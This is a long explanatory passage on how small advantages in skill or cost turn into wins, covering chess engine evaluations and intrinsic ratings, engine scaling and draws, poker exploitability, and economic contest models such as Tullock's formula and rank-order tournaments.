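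That exchange rate depends on who is playing, and Lichess based its formula on games between players rated 2300. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a Lichess blog post, fits the same kind of curve to slow games between evenly matched players, at least one of them rated above 2500. Its constant is 0.007545, about twice Lichess's, so a one-pawn lead gives an expected score of 68%, equivalent to about 131 rating points. Stronger players waste fewer advantages, so each centipawn matters more in their games. The fitted curve overestimates the expected score for leads of three pawns or more, since even grandmasters sometimes fail to win from there.

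### Why equal losses do unequal damage

On Lichess's curve, a player who loses 300 centipawns in a level position goes from a 50% chance of winning to 25%. A player who loses 300 when 1,200 ahead goes from 98.8% to 96.5%. Average centipawn loss counts both mistakes equally, so it can make a player look careless for choosing a safe, simple move in a won game.

One remedy is to measure losses in game points. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, added up the expected points that leading grandmasters lost through their errors. Magnus Carlsen lost an average of 0.66 points per game, Garry Kasparov 0.71 and Bobby Fischer 0.75. But all three scored 157 on an index that combines errors with results. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more mistakes from his opponents. Weaker opponents might also explain Fischer's score, because these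 scores are not adjusted for opponents' ratings.

### Ratings from moves alone

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan and his colleague Guy Haworth used engine evaluations to estimate players' ratings without looking at game results. They took games between players whose ratings were both close to the same round number, such as 2700 or 2600. They had Rybka 3, then a leading engine, evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

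They gave each centipawn less weight the further ahead one side was, dividing it by 1 + z when the lead was z pawns. Going from level to one pawn behind counts as a loss of 0.69 "scaled pawns", while going from three pawns ahead to two counts as a loss of only 0.29. They chose this scale because average losses in more than 150,000 games were larger when one side was ahead, and the scale removed most of that difference.

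They then described each group of players with two numbers. Sensitivity, s, reflects how small a difference between moves the players notice, and consistency, c, reflects how reliably they avoid bad moves. If players choose the best move with probability p₀, the model says that they choose a move that is δ scaled pawns worse with probability p₀ raised to the power

e^((δ/s)^c),

and the probabilities of all the moves add up to one. Suppose a position has only two sensible moves, and one is 0.3 scaled pawns worse than the other. With the values that Regan and Haworth found, players rated 2700 choose the better move about 80% of the time and players rated 2200 about 75%.

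Stronger players may face harder positions, which would distort a direct comparison of players' errors. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) therefore calculates the average error that each fitted model would make on the same positions, taken from three world championship events. The table lists these errors beside the share of moves in the 2011 data that matched Rybka's first choice.

| Elo rating | Moves matching Rybka's first choice | Average error per move, in scaled pawns | Rating on Regan's line |
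|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.0572 | 2689 |
| 2600 | 54.2% | 0.0624 | 2609 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 0.0689 | 2509 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.0749 | 2417 |
| 2300 | 50.3% | 0.0843 | 2272 |
| 2200 | 48.3% | 0.0883 | 2210 |

The last column comes from the straight line that Regan fitted to the errors:

rating = 3571 − 15413 × average error.

Regan tested the method on about 52,000 moves from top tournaments. The players' official ratings averaged 2760, and the line gave 2742. The method is much less precise for one player in one match. Fischer's 680 moves in the 1972 world championship match give a rating of 2650, with a 95% interval from 2434 to 2867.

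### One game of 30 decisions

On Regan's line, a player rated 100 points higher has an average error about 0.0065 scaled pawns smaller, which is 7 to 11% of the average error of the players in the table. That player's expected score against the lower-rated one is 64%.

Regan estimates that a game contains about 30 important decisions, so the difference over a whole game is 30 × 0.0065, or about 0.19 scaled pawns. A player who slips from a level position to one pawn behind loses 0.69 scaled pawns, so the player with the 100-point advantage makes the equivalent of one fewer such slip every three or four games.

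Larger differences work the same way. Over 30 decisions, a player rated 2700 makes errors totaling about 1.7 scaled pawns, and a player rated 2200 about 2.6. The stronger player's total is only 35% smaller, but their expected score against the weaker player is 95%.

These results fit the accumulation rule reasonably well. If luck has a standard deviation of about 0.1 scaled pawns per decision, an edge of 0.0065 per decision gives a 64% chance of having the smaller total error after 30 decisions. That standard deviation is believable for players who match the engine's choice about half the time and otherwise lose 0.13 to 0.17 on average. But a chess result isn't a simple total of errors, because one bad mistake can end the game.

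### Is the line straight?

Regan fitted the 2012 line only to players rated 2200 to 2700. In *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), Regan recalled that the data for ratings of 1600 to 2000 already looked "wonky". Once Regan had many more games, covering ratings from 1000 to 2800, the relationship between rating and how often players matched the engine's first choice was clearly curved.

Either the relationship really bends, or the ratings of weaker players were wrong. The statistician Jeff Sonas argued for the second explanation in a 2023 study with FIDE. He found that results had drifted away from the Elo formula's predictions, mainly in games involving players rated below 2000, and proposed compressing the range from 1000 to 2000 into 1400 to 2000. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Regan showed that this change would make the curve nearly straight. When a move counted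 as a match if it was among the engine's top three and lost no more than half a pawn, the curve looked like a straight line with a kink at 2000. FIDE raised the lower ratings in March 2024.

Regan's evidence for a straight line is therefore good between ratings of about 2000 and 2700. Extending the line to perfect play is much riskier. The 2012 line reaches zero error at 3571, whereas a line based on top-three matches reaches 100% near 4000 and one based on first-choice matches only at about 5400. Regan doesn't treat a 100% match as perfection, since even the top programs agree on only 75 to 80% of moves. The choice of engine also matters, because Rybka at the search depth Regan used probably played at about 2650 to 2700 and so may have marked some good moves by the best players as errors.

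### Alliot's model of the world champions

Two players can have the same average error even if one loses a little on many moves and the other plays almost perfectly but occasionally blunders. Jean-Marc Alliot, a computer scientist in Toulouse, built a model that keeps track of how a player's mistakes are distributed. According to CNRS News' *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?* (2017), Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, took 62,000 hours of computing time to evaluate more than two million positions from the 26,000 games that world champions had played since Wilhelm Steinitz in the 19th century.

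Alliot used these evaluations to build a Markov matrix for each champion, a table showing how often the champion's moves led from one evaluation to another. Each row stands for an evaluation before the move and each column for an evaluation after it. Applying two champions' matrices in turn, starting from a level position, gives the chance of each final evaluation in a game between them, and so the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

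In a simplified model, a position is either level, won for Anna or won for Ben. Suppose Anna turns a level position into a lost one on 1% of her moves, Ben does so on 2% of his, and a won position always stays won. After 30 moves each, Anna has won about 40% of the games, Ben has won about 20%, and the other 40% are still level. If a level game counts as half a win, Anna's expected score is about 60%, although the players' chances of a serious mistake differ by only one percentage point per move.

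Many of the champions had played each other, so Alliot could compare the predictions with real results. CNRS's *When artificial intelligence evaluates chess champions* reports that the predictions were very close to those results and more accurate than predictions from Elo ratings. The test probably made the model look somewhat better than it is, because the games it predicted seem to have been among those used to build it.

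The predicted differences are small. Friedel (2017), in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, reproduces a table in which each champion plays at the level of his best year. Carlsen's expected score is 52% against Vladimir Kramnik, 54% against Fischer and Kasparov, and 60% against Rustam Kasimdzhanov, the weakest of the ten players listed. A 52% score corresponds to a 14-point Elo advantage, and 60% to about 70 points.

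### What a few engine moves are worth

Cheating in chess usually means getting moves from an engine. Someone who does this on every move wins easily but is easy to catch, so a careful cheater asks for help only a few times per game. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026) measured how much that helps. Two equally strong, deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish played each other, and a full-strength version could replace a limited number of White's moves.

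The timing of the help was crucial. In one version of the experiment, the helper stepped in at random moments. In another, it stepped in only when it estimated that its own move would give White a much higher expected score than the move White was likely to play.

| Engine moves per game | White's average score, random moments | White's average score, well-chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
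| 1 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

One well-chosen move helped more than five random ones, which gave an average score of 0.585. One well-chosen move added about 115 Elo points, and four added almost 400. A simple rule for using one move did nearly as well. The helper waited until its move would raise the expected score by at least 0.205, which gave White an average score of 0.656. On Lichess's curve, a gain of 0.205 is like avoiding a loss of more than two pawns in a level position.

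Keren expects smaller gains for people, who more often fail to win from good positions. Comparing engine games with human games suggested subtracting about 0.08, which would leave about 0.59 for one move and 0.83 for four. Nobody has yet tested this on human games.

Keren's results also show the limits of an average such as 0.0065 scaled pawns per move. Most moves hardly affect the outcome of the game, so a player who improves on a few critical decisions gains far more than one who improves by the same total amount on moves that matter little.

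### Predicting expert moves in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a typical position offers more than a hundred moves. By 2015, neural networks could predict the next move in human games more than half the time. Researchers did not know whether this accuracy would make a program strong, since a network might predict the routine moves and miss the decisive ones.

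An early example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Silver (2016) describes a 13-layer network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted 57.0% of expert moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best network from other research groups. When the team put networks of different accuracy into AlphaGo, small gains in accuracy made the program much stronger.

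But agreeing with experts helps a program only if they play better than it does. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero entirely on games against itself. Its network predicted human moves less accurately than a similar network trained to copy them, but it played much better. Similarly, agreeing with Rybka's evaluations of chess moves doesn't help a player who is stronger than Rybka.

AlphaGo also had to trade accuracy against speed, because larger networks predicted moves better but took longer, which left less time to search ahead. The main network needed about 3 milliseconds to choose a move. A much simpler model predicted moves correctly only 24.2% of the time but needed just 2 microseconds, so AlphaGo used it to play out simulated games.

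### What extra speed is worth

Chess engines also play better when they can search more positions, so a faster computer or more efficient code makes them stronger. Stockfish's developers found that, for speed gains of up to about 5%, each extra 1% adds about 2.1 Elo points in games with 10 seconds per side and about 1.4 points in games with 60 seconds per side. Each side also gets a small amount of extra time per move.

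An engine that is 1% faster, with an advantage of 1.4 Elo points, has an expected score of 50.2%. If half the games end in draws, it needs a match of about 80,000 games to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead. Stockfish's developers can still use such small improvements because computers can play that many games and the gains add up.

Large differences in thinking time show up much sooner. In an older test of 1,000 games, one copy of Stockfish had eight times as long to think as the other. It won 561 games and lost 5, a difference of about 218 Elo points, or 73 per doubling of thinking time. Better software can be worth even more. In the 60-second tests, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as much time to play as well as Stockfish 17.

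Extra time has helped Stockfish less as the engine has improved. In games with 5 seconds per side, 20% more time added 38 points for Stockfish 7 but only about 25 for Stockfish 15.

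## Draws and near-perfect play

Extra thinking time helps stronger engines less, partly because they draw so many of their games. In chess a player can make small errors and still draw, so when both sides make only small enough errors, the better one rarely wins.

### The drawing margin

Noughts and crosses ends in a draw with good play, wherever the first player starts, so no first move is a mistake. But if the first player takes a corner, the second player must take the centre, because every other reply loses against good play.

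Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw with perfect play. Nobody has proved the same for chess, though nearly all experts believe it. The drawing margin is how much error a player can make in such a game before a draw becomes a loss.

A simple model shows how the margin affects a stronger player's advantage. Suppose a player wins a game only if their errors add up to more than one pawn less than their opponent's. On average, Anna's total is smaller than Ben's by 0.36 standard deviations of the difference. Without the margin, she would win 64% of the games, like a chess player with a 100-point rating advantage. Both players' errors halve from each row of the table to the next.

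| Standard deviation of the difference | Anna's average lead | Anna wins | Draws | Ben wins | Anna's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pawns | 0.72 pawns | 44% | 36% | 19% | 62% |
| 1 pawn | 0.36 pawns | 26% | 65% | 9% | 59% |
| 0.5 pawns | 0.18 pawns | 5% | 94% | 1% | 52% |
| 0.25 pawns | 0.09 pawns | 0.01% | 99.99% | Almost never | 50.01% |

Anna is better than Ben by the same proportion in every row, yet her advantage in points shrinks almost to zero. Her ratio of wins to losses rises from about 2 to 1 in the first row to about 20 to 1 in the last, where only about one game in 7,000 has a winner.

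Real engine games have a similar flat stretch. Stockfish scales its evaluation so that a lead of 1.0 means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent, in games with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. At 0.0 a draw is nearly certain. Lichess's curve for human games is steepest at zero, so a small lead matters most in a level position. Between strong engines, an extra tenth of a pawn hardly matters in a level position and matters most when the lead is already around 1.0.

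### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. The ICCF's world championship finals show how results change as players' errors shrink.

Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence chess championship with 12 more wins than losses. The winner had six wins in 16 games in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and three in 16 games in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd championship with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

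The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), 126 of its 136 games were drawn. The other ten were wins against Aleksandr Dronov, the winner of the 29th championship, who died suddenly during the event. The ten players who gained those wins drew all their other games and shared the title with 8½ points each. The remaining six drew all 16 of their games and missed the title by half a point, though nothing they did on the board separated them from the winners. Their games with Dronov had presumably finished before he died.

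The 34th final may end the same way. A little over half of the final's 105 games had finished by August 2026, and all of them were drawn, according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026). In many correspondence tournaments, around 98% of games are drawn, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025).

The players are still trying to win. The Spectator reported that Edwards spent thousands of hours on one game of the 32nd final without winning it. In a game against Sergey Osipov, Edwards planned to make Black push a pawn three more squares, after which White's rooks would break through. The first square took 37 moves. Edwards thought the second was also possible but would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. Chess without that rule would have a narrower drawing margin.

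Draws between peers show that neither side makes errors large enough for the other to exploit, not that either plays perfectly. A better opponent might still exploit some of their errors. But when all 126 games played to a finish in a tournament are draws, there is little room for skill to affect the result.

### Balanced and lopsided openings

Engines have the same problem. From the normal starting position, or any balanced opening, the best ones draw nearly 100% of their games against rivals of similar strength, especially with more time or faster computers. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. Equal engines would almost never split their decisive games 19 to 2, so the winner is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to an advantage of only about 60 Elo points.

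Testers get around this by starting games from openings that already give one side a clear advantage. Kaufman, in *Super Tournament XXXVII*, puts the evaluation of normal openings at roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and that of UHO, a widely used set of lopsided openings, closer to 1 than to 0. The UHO openings that Stefan Pohl uses to test engines are part of a package called Anti Draw Openings.

The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides in between, so neither benefits from the opening's advantage. An engine wins the pair if, for example, it wins with the better side and draws with the worse one. Openings with an evaluation near 1.0 work well because the game starts at the edge of the drawing margin, where a slightly better move can turn a draw into a win. Much more lopsided openings would be as useless as level ones, since the side with the advantage would always win and every pair would end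 1–1.

Stockfish's developers measured how much the choice of openings matters by playing version 17 against version 14, with about 71,700 games in each match. They also gave the older version extra time. The table lists version 17's lead in Elo points.

| Time per side | Openings | Equal time | Version 14 has 4 times as long | Version 14 has 8 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | Balanced | 108 | 11 | −15 |
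| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | Lopsided | 165 | 42 | −18 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | Balanced | 72 | 19 | 7 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | Lopsided | 164 | 88 | 46 |

Version 17 leads by about 165 points in both fast and slow games that start from lopsided openings. With balanced openings, its lead falls from 108 points in fast games to 72 in slow ones, because both engines make fewer game-losing errors when they have more time.

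Each doubling of thinking time also helps less from balanced openings than from lopsided ones. Doubling an engine's speed has much the same effect as doubling its time. In the 60-second games from balanced openings, the first two doublings of version 14's time each cut the newer engine's lead by 26 points, and the third cut it by only 12. From lopsided openings, the first two each cut it by 38 points and the third by 42, so the gains did not shrink.

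The same pattern appears when one side has more hardware. In older tests, Stockfish running on eight threads led a copy running on one by 327 Elo points in 10-second games, a quarter of which were drawn. In 60-second games, just over half of which were drawn, the lead was 179 points.

A small lead in points can still be reliable. In the 60-second games from balanced openings, with equal time, version 17 won 13,475 pairs of games and lost 131, while 62% of the pairs finished level. Even when version 14 had eight times as much time, version 17 led by 7 points and won three times as many pairs as it lost. Because so many games are drawn, luck has little effect on the score, and version 17 would need a match of only about 260 games to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead. Without draws, an engine with the same 7-point lead would need about 6,500 games. Engine developers now often count pairs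 for this reason. When the Stockfish project released version 19 in 2026, it reported a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and more than three pairs won for each pair lost.

Perfect knowledge of part of the game also helps a stronger engine less. Tablebases record perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. In 10-second games from lopsided openings, a tablebase covering up to six pieces added about 16 Elo points to Stockfish 11 but less than 3 to Stockfish 15, whose own endgame play was already good enough in most cases.

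Small gaps stop affecting the result when both sides stay inside the drawing margin, and they matter again when games start near its edge. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) deliberately starts games there by using unbalanced openings. In the final of its 19th season, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero were still level after about half of the 100 games. As the openings became more unbalanced, Stockfish won more often from its good positions and finished ahead by 54.5 to 45.5.

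Correspondence players have begun to try the same remedy. ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* started in September 2025 with seven players rated 2500 or higher, who play each other twice from openings that TCEC selected.

Another proposal changes the scoring instead of the openings. In a test tournament that began in November 2025, a win counts 5–0 and an even draw 2–2, but a player who has more material at the end of a drawn game gets 3 points and the opponent 1. Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, devised the system to separate players who would otherwise tie. It lets a small advantage earn extra points even when it isn't enough to win the game. One reader of Nickel's article objected that material is a poor measure of who has the better position, and that players would stop sacrificing pieces for an attack.

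### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

Many games have no drawing margin because their payoffs vary continuously, as winnings in poker do. Even so, the loss from a small gap is limited, at least in two-player zero-sum games.

The limit comes from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can do better on average by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each option a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, a given player gets the same average payoff in every equilibrium. This payoff is called the value of the game, and it is zero for rock-paper-scissors.

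A strategy's exploitability is how far its average payoff falls below the value of the game against its worst possible opponent. Suppose Ben plays rock-paper-scissors for a $1 stake and picks rock 36% of the time and the other two options 32% each. His worst opponent always picks paper, which wins 36% of the games and loses 32%. Ben loses 4 cents per game on average, so his exploitability is 4 cents.

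If the game's value to a player is v and the player's strategy has exploitability g, then by definition the player's average payoff is at least v − g against any opponent. If the opponent's strategy has exploitability h, the player's average payoff is at most v + h for the same reason. The average payoff between two nearly perfect players therefore lies between v − g and v + h.

This guarantee is stronger than the limit on scores near an optimum, because g and h are already in units of the prize. The limit on scores doesn't cover how scores turn into prizes. But the rule does not extend to games with three or more players, where two opponents can together do more harm than either could alone.

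Low exploitability also protects a player, but that player may not take full advantage of weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays the equilibrium breaks even on average against a person who always picks rock, even though always picking paper would win every game. A high average score does not imply low exploitability, since even Go programs that beat all human players can have weaknesses that a specialised opponent finds.

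### A poker game solved to within a thousandth of a bet

Exploitability is hard to calculate in a game that people play, because it means finding the best reply to every choice a strategy makes. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues calculated it for a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. The game has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ situations where a player must act.

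Their program improved its strategy by playing against itself. In each round, it went through the whole game and calculated how much better each alternative choice would have done than its current strategy. The running total of these differences for a choice is its regret. The program then made choices with high regret more often. It never let a total fall below zero, so a choice that had looked bad for a long time could return as soon as it proved useful. After 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each game. A player who folded every hand against constant raises would lose about 750 thousandths per game.

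Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved, a term they defined using a hypothetical person who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and always makes the best possible reply to the program's strategy. This person would play about 61 million games. The result of one game has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so the total has a standard deviation of about 39,000. The person could expect to win only about 60,000 big blinds in total, and would have about a 6% chance of being behind at the end. Bowling and colleagues had set the threshold at 5%, which corresponds to an exploitability of about one thousandth of a big blind per game.

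The same calculation shows that the perfect opponent would be ahead about 94% of the time after one lifetime and almost always after ten, because the expected winnings grow faster than the noise. Computers can play that many games. An opponent with any weakness of its own would take longer to profit from the gap, and one more exploitable than the program might never profit.

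## How the rules for dividing the prize magnify or mute an edge

A poker player who is slightly better than an opponent wins slightly more money on average. In many other contests, one side takes the whole prize, such as a contract, a promotion or a patent. The value of an edge in these contests depends on how reliably the better side wins.

### The Tullock formula

Economists use a contest success function to turn rivals' efforts into chances of winning. The best-known one comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study lobbying. If two rivals put in efforts x and y, the first wins with probability

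x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r sets how decisive the contest is. With r = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of effort buys one ticket. If Anna has 102 tickets and Ben has 100, Anna wins 102 times out of 202, or 50.5% of the time. The table shows the effect of the same 2% edge at other exponents.

| Exponent r | Anna's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50.5% |
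| 10 | 54.9% |
| 100 | 87.9% |
| No limit (the higher effort always wins) | 100% |

For small edges, the chance of winning is about 50% plus r/4 times the edge, so each extra unit of r raises Anna's chance by about half a percentage point.

The Elo formula is the same function on a logarithmic scale. A 2% edge equals about 3.4 Elo points per unit of r, or 34 points at r = 10 and 344 at r = 100.

In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain the exponent r as a measure of how little luck matters. Suppose each rival's performance is effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factor follows a particular distribution, the chances of winning are exactly Tullock's, and r is high when luck varies little. At r = 0, effort makes no difference. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins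 but everyone pays their bid. Races between traders to act first on the same news come close to this.

### Measuring decisiveness in sport

Sports leagues record both scores and results, so researchers can estimate r from real contests. In the late 1970s the baseball writer Bill James noticed that a team's share of wins is close to

(runs scored)² / ((runs scored)² + (runs allowed)²),

which is Tullock's formula with r = 2. People call it the Pythagorean formula because of the squares. The New York Yankees scored 897 runs in 2002 and allowed 697, so the formula predicts about 101 wins in a 162-game season. They won 103. According to *Relieving and Readjusting Pythagoras* (2014), an exponent near 1.83 fits better and misses a team's record by three to four games a season on average.

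Other sports have different exponents. Daryl Morey, later a basketball executive, found that an exponent of 13.91 worked for professional basketball. The tennis row in the table comes from the chances of a player who wins 51% of points.

| Contest | Exponent | Share of contests won by a side that scores 2% more |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 1.83 | 50.9% |
| American football | 2.37 | 51.2% |
| Tennis, best of three sets | 10.8 | 55.3% |
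| Professional basketball | 13.91 | 56.8% |

A 2% scoring advantage adds about one and a half wins over a 162-game baseball season and five or six over an 82-game basketball season.

The main reason is the number of scoring chances. Let σ be the standard deviation of a team's score from game to game, as a fraction of its average score. If the two teams' scores are independent and roughly normal, a small scoring edge has the same effect as in Tullock's formula with

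r ≈ 2 / (σ√π) ≈ 1.13 / σ.

A basketball team with a 50% chance of scoring two points on each of 100 possessions averages 100 points, with a standard deviation of 10. That makes σ = 0.1 and r about 11, not far from Morey's figure. A baseball team scores about 4.5 runs a game. If runs came independently, σ would be 0.47 and r about 2.4. The real exponent is lower because runs come in clusters (one hit can bring home several runners), which makes scores vary more. Four times as many scoring chances would halve σ and double r.

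*A Derivation of the Pythagorean Won-Loss Formula in Baseball* derives the formula more exactly. It assumes that runs per game follow a Weibull distribution, a lopsided hump-shaped curve, and that the two teams' scores are independent. Fitting this model to the 14 American League teams of 2004 also gives an exponent of about 1.8.

Basketball has a higher exponent than baseball, but its scores are also closer together, so the best basketball teams don't necessarily dominate their league more than the best baseball teams do. The 2002 Yankees outscored their opponents by 29%. A basketball team with that margin would win about 97% of its games, but no team gets near it over a season.

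### Prizes for rank

Some employers also pay by rank. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied a firm that pays a fixed high wage to whichever of two workers produces more and a fixed low wage to the other, whatever the margin. Each worker's output is skill plus luck, and workers choose how much to invest in skill.

Suppose a unit of output is worth $1,000 to the firm, and luck has a standard deviation of 10 units for each worker. Between equal rivals, one extra unit of skill raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.8%. For that gain to be worth $1,000 to the worker, the winner's wage must exceed the loser's by about $35,000. With half as much luck, an extra unit raises the chance by 5.6 percentage points, and a difference of about $17,700 is enough. Lazear and Rosen proved that, if workers don't mind risk, a tournament with the right wage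 difference leads them to invest exactly as much as paying them per unit would.

The tournament therefore rewards an edge fairly on average but very unevenly in any one case. A worker who finishes slightly ahead gets $35,000 more than the loser. Lazear and Rosen used this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, though the person's skills obviously haven't. In their view, the president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone lower down.

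Their model also requires a good deal of luck in the outcome. With too little luck, no steady level of investment exists, because a rival can always gain by investing slightly more.

### Superstars

Small differences in quality can also lead to large differences in income when no employer has set a prize. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* summarises Sherwin Rosen's 1981 explanation. First, a worse performer is a poor substitute for a better one, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to an outstanding one. Second, one performance can serve a huge audience at little extra cost.

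Suppose two singers charge the same price, and most listeners slightly prefer the first. If both sing in halls with 1,000 seats, the first fills hers and the second sings to people who couldn't get a seat. Once they sell recordings, the first singer can supply everyone, and the second sells only to those who prefer her. The gap in quality hasn't changed, but the gap in income is far larger because recordings are cheap to copy.

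Economists disagree about whether talent explains stardom. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, contrasts Rosen's view with his own, that stars can emerge even among equally talented artists. People enjoy an artist more when they already know the work and can talk about it with others, so an early lead in popularity can grow by itself. If Adler is right, large differences in income are poor evidence of any edge in quality.

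### Price competition and thin margins

Price competition between identical products is close to a contest in which the better side always wins. Suppose two bakeries make the same loaf, one for $1.00 and the other for $0.98, and every customer buys whichever is priced lower. The second bakery can charge just under $1.00, which the first cannot match without a loss. Its 2% edge wins it every sale but limits its profit to less than 2 cents a loaf.

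Even so, a small saving can be a large share of profit when margins are thin, as with the haulier's shorter routes. If a firm with revenue of 100 and costs of 97 cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises by about a third, from 3 to 3.97. With costs of 70, the same cut raises profit by only 2.3%.

Thin margins also give the lower-cost firm power over its rival. Suppose both firms start with revenue of 100 and costs of 97. One cuts its costs by 1%, then lowers its price by 3%. If the rival matches the new price and sales stay the same, the rival earns nothing, while the lower-cost firm still earns 0.97. Only the lower-cost firm can keep this up for years.

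### What mutes an edge

Noise in the judging makes an edge less decisive. If a judge can't tell two bids apart half the time and tosses a coin in those cases, a contestant who would otherwise win 87.9% of the time wins only 69%.

Dividing the prize also helps the runners-up. Suppose Anna is 2% stronger than three equal rivals, the exponent is 10, and the sponsor has $300 to give away. With a single prize, Anna can expect about $87, 16% more than the $75 she would get if all four were equal. If the sponsor draws three winners of $100 each, one after another by the same formula, she can expect about $80, or 7% more. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* describes a similar pattern for contests in which the highest effort always wins. When the prizes are identical, as many contestants come out ahead on average as there are prizes, so with a single prize only the strongest does.

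Price matters less when products differ. Imagine a street with a café at each end, customers spread evenly along it, and coffee at $3. If customers would pay $1 to avoid walking the length of the street, a café that cuts its price by 2%, or 6 cents, attracts 53% of them instead of half. If they would pay only 5 cents, the same cut attracts all of them.

Some customers deliberately buy from more than one seller, as many companies do with AI models. A manufacturer that wants a second supplier in case the first fails might place 60% of its orders with the cheaper one and 40% with the other. Being 1% cheaper is then worth a fifth of the orders instead of all of them.

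### Spending away the prize

So far the rivals' efforts have been fixed. When rivals can choose how much to spend, both have reason to spend more in a decisive contest, and together they may use up most of the prize trying to win it.

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth V and each spends x. If one spends 1% more, its chance of winning rises by r/4 percentage points, which is worth 0.01 × rV/4, and the extra spending costs 0.01x. Each therefore raises its spending until x = rV/4. Together they spend half the prize at r = 1 and all of it at r = 2. More rivals also increase the total. Under the formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), four equal rivals in a raffle (r = 1) spend three-quarters of the prize, and when r is 2 or more, equal rivals gain nothing on average, however many there are.

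According to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), if each extra raffle ticket costs a player more than the last, the players never waste the whole prize, however many enter. If a player's total cost grows with the square of the number of tickets they buy, the players' combined spending never exceeds half the prize.

When the highest effort always wins, no fixed level of spending is stable, because a rival could beat it by a little, so both sides have to be unpredictable. Suppose the prize is worth $100, and a unit of effort costs Ben $1 and Anna 98 cents. Ben will never put in more than 100 units, so Anna could put in just over 100, win for certain and keep about $2. In equilibrium, Anna gains $2 on average and Ben averages zero. Both choose their efforts at random between 0 and 100 units, except that Ben stays out 2% of the time.

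Anna wins only 51% of these contests. She would win every time if she always put in 2% more effort than Ben, but she can't count on that because Ben chooses his effort too. Together they spend $98 to win $100. If her costs were half of Ben's, she would win 75% of the time and they would spend only $50, so the waste is greatest when the rivals are nearly equal.

Ewerhart (2017) found in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* that a little noise does not change these average gains. The rivals' knowledge of each other matters more. Kirkegaard (2010) showed in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* that the rule that unequal rivals spend less depends on each knowing how strong the other is.

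### What people do in experiments

Outside sport, these models are hard to test in the field. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, point out that researchers can often see who won a war, an election or a patent race but not how much effort each side put in. Most tests therefore take place in laboratories.

The first test of Tullock's model, in 1989, had pairs of people bid for $8 in a raffle. The model predicts bids of $2 each, and participants bid $2.24 on average. Later experiments found much more overspending. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) reports a median excess of 72% over the prediction across 30 experiments. At that rate, two rivals together would spend 86% of the prize, and four would spend more than it is worth. In several experiments the average participant lost money.

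Part of the reason is that people like to win. Sheremeta had groups of four compete repeatedly for a prize of 120 and then once for a prize of zero. More than 40% of participants still paid to compete for the zero prize, and those who paid more for it had also tended to spend more when the prize was 120.

Mistakes are another reason. In an experiment with a prize of 120, the best bid was 22.5. Participants who could bid up to 60 bid 29.3 on average, and those who could bid only up to 40 bid 21.0. Both limits were above the best bid, so neither should have mattered, but people who choose partly at random bid less when the range is smaller.

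In *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, Chowdhury and Marini (2024) reanalysed the 30 experiments and found that overspending is higher when there are more rivals and when people play only once. Both findings come from just 39 averages from five Western countries.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that overspending is common in raffles and in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders, but not necessarily in rank-order tournaments or two-person all-pay auctions.

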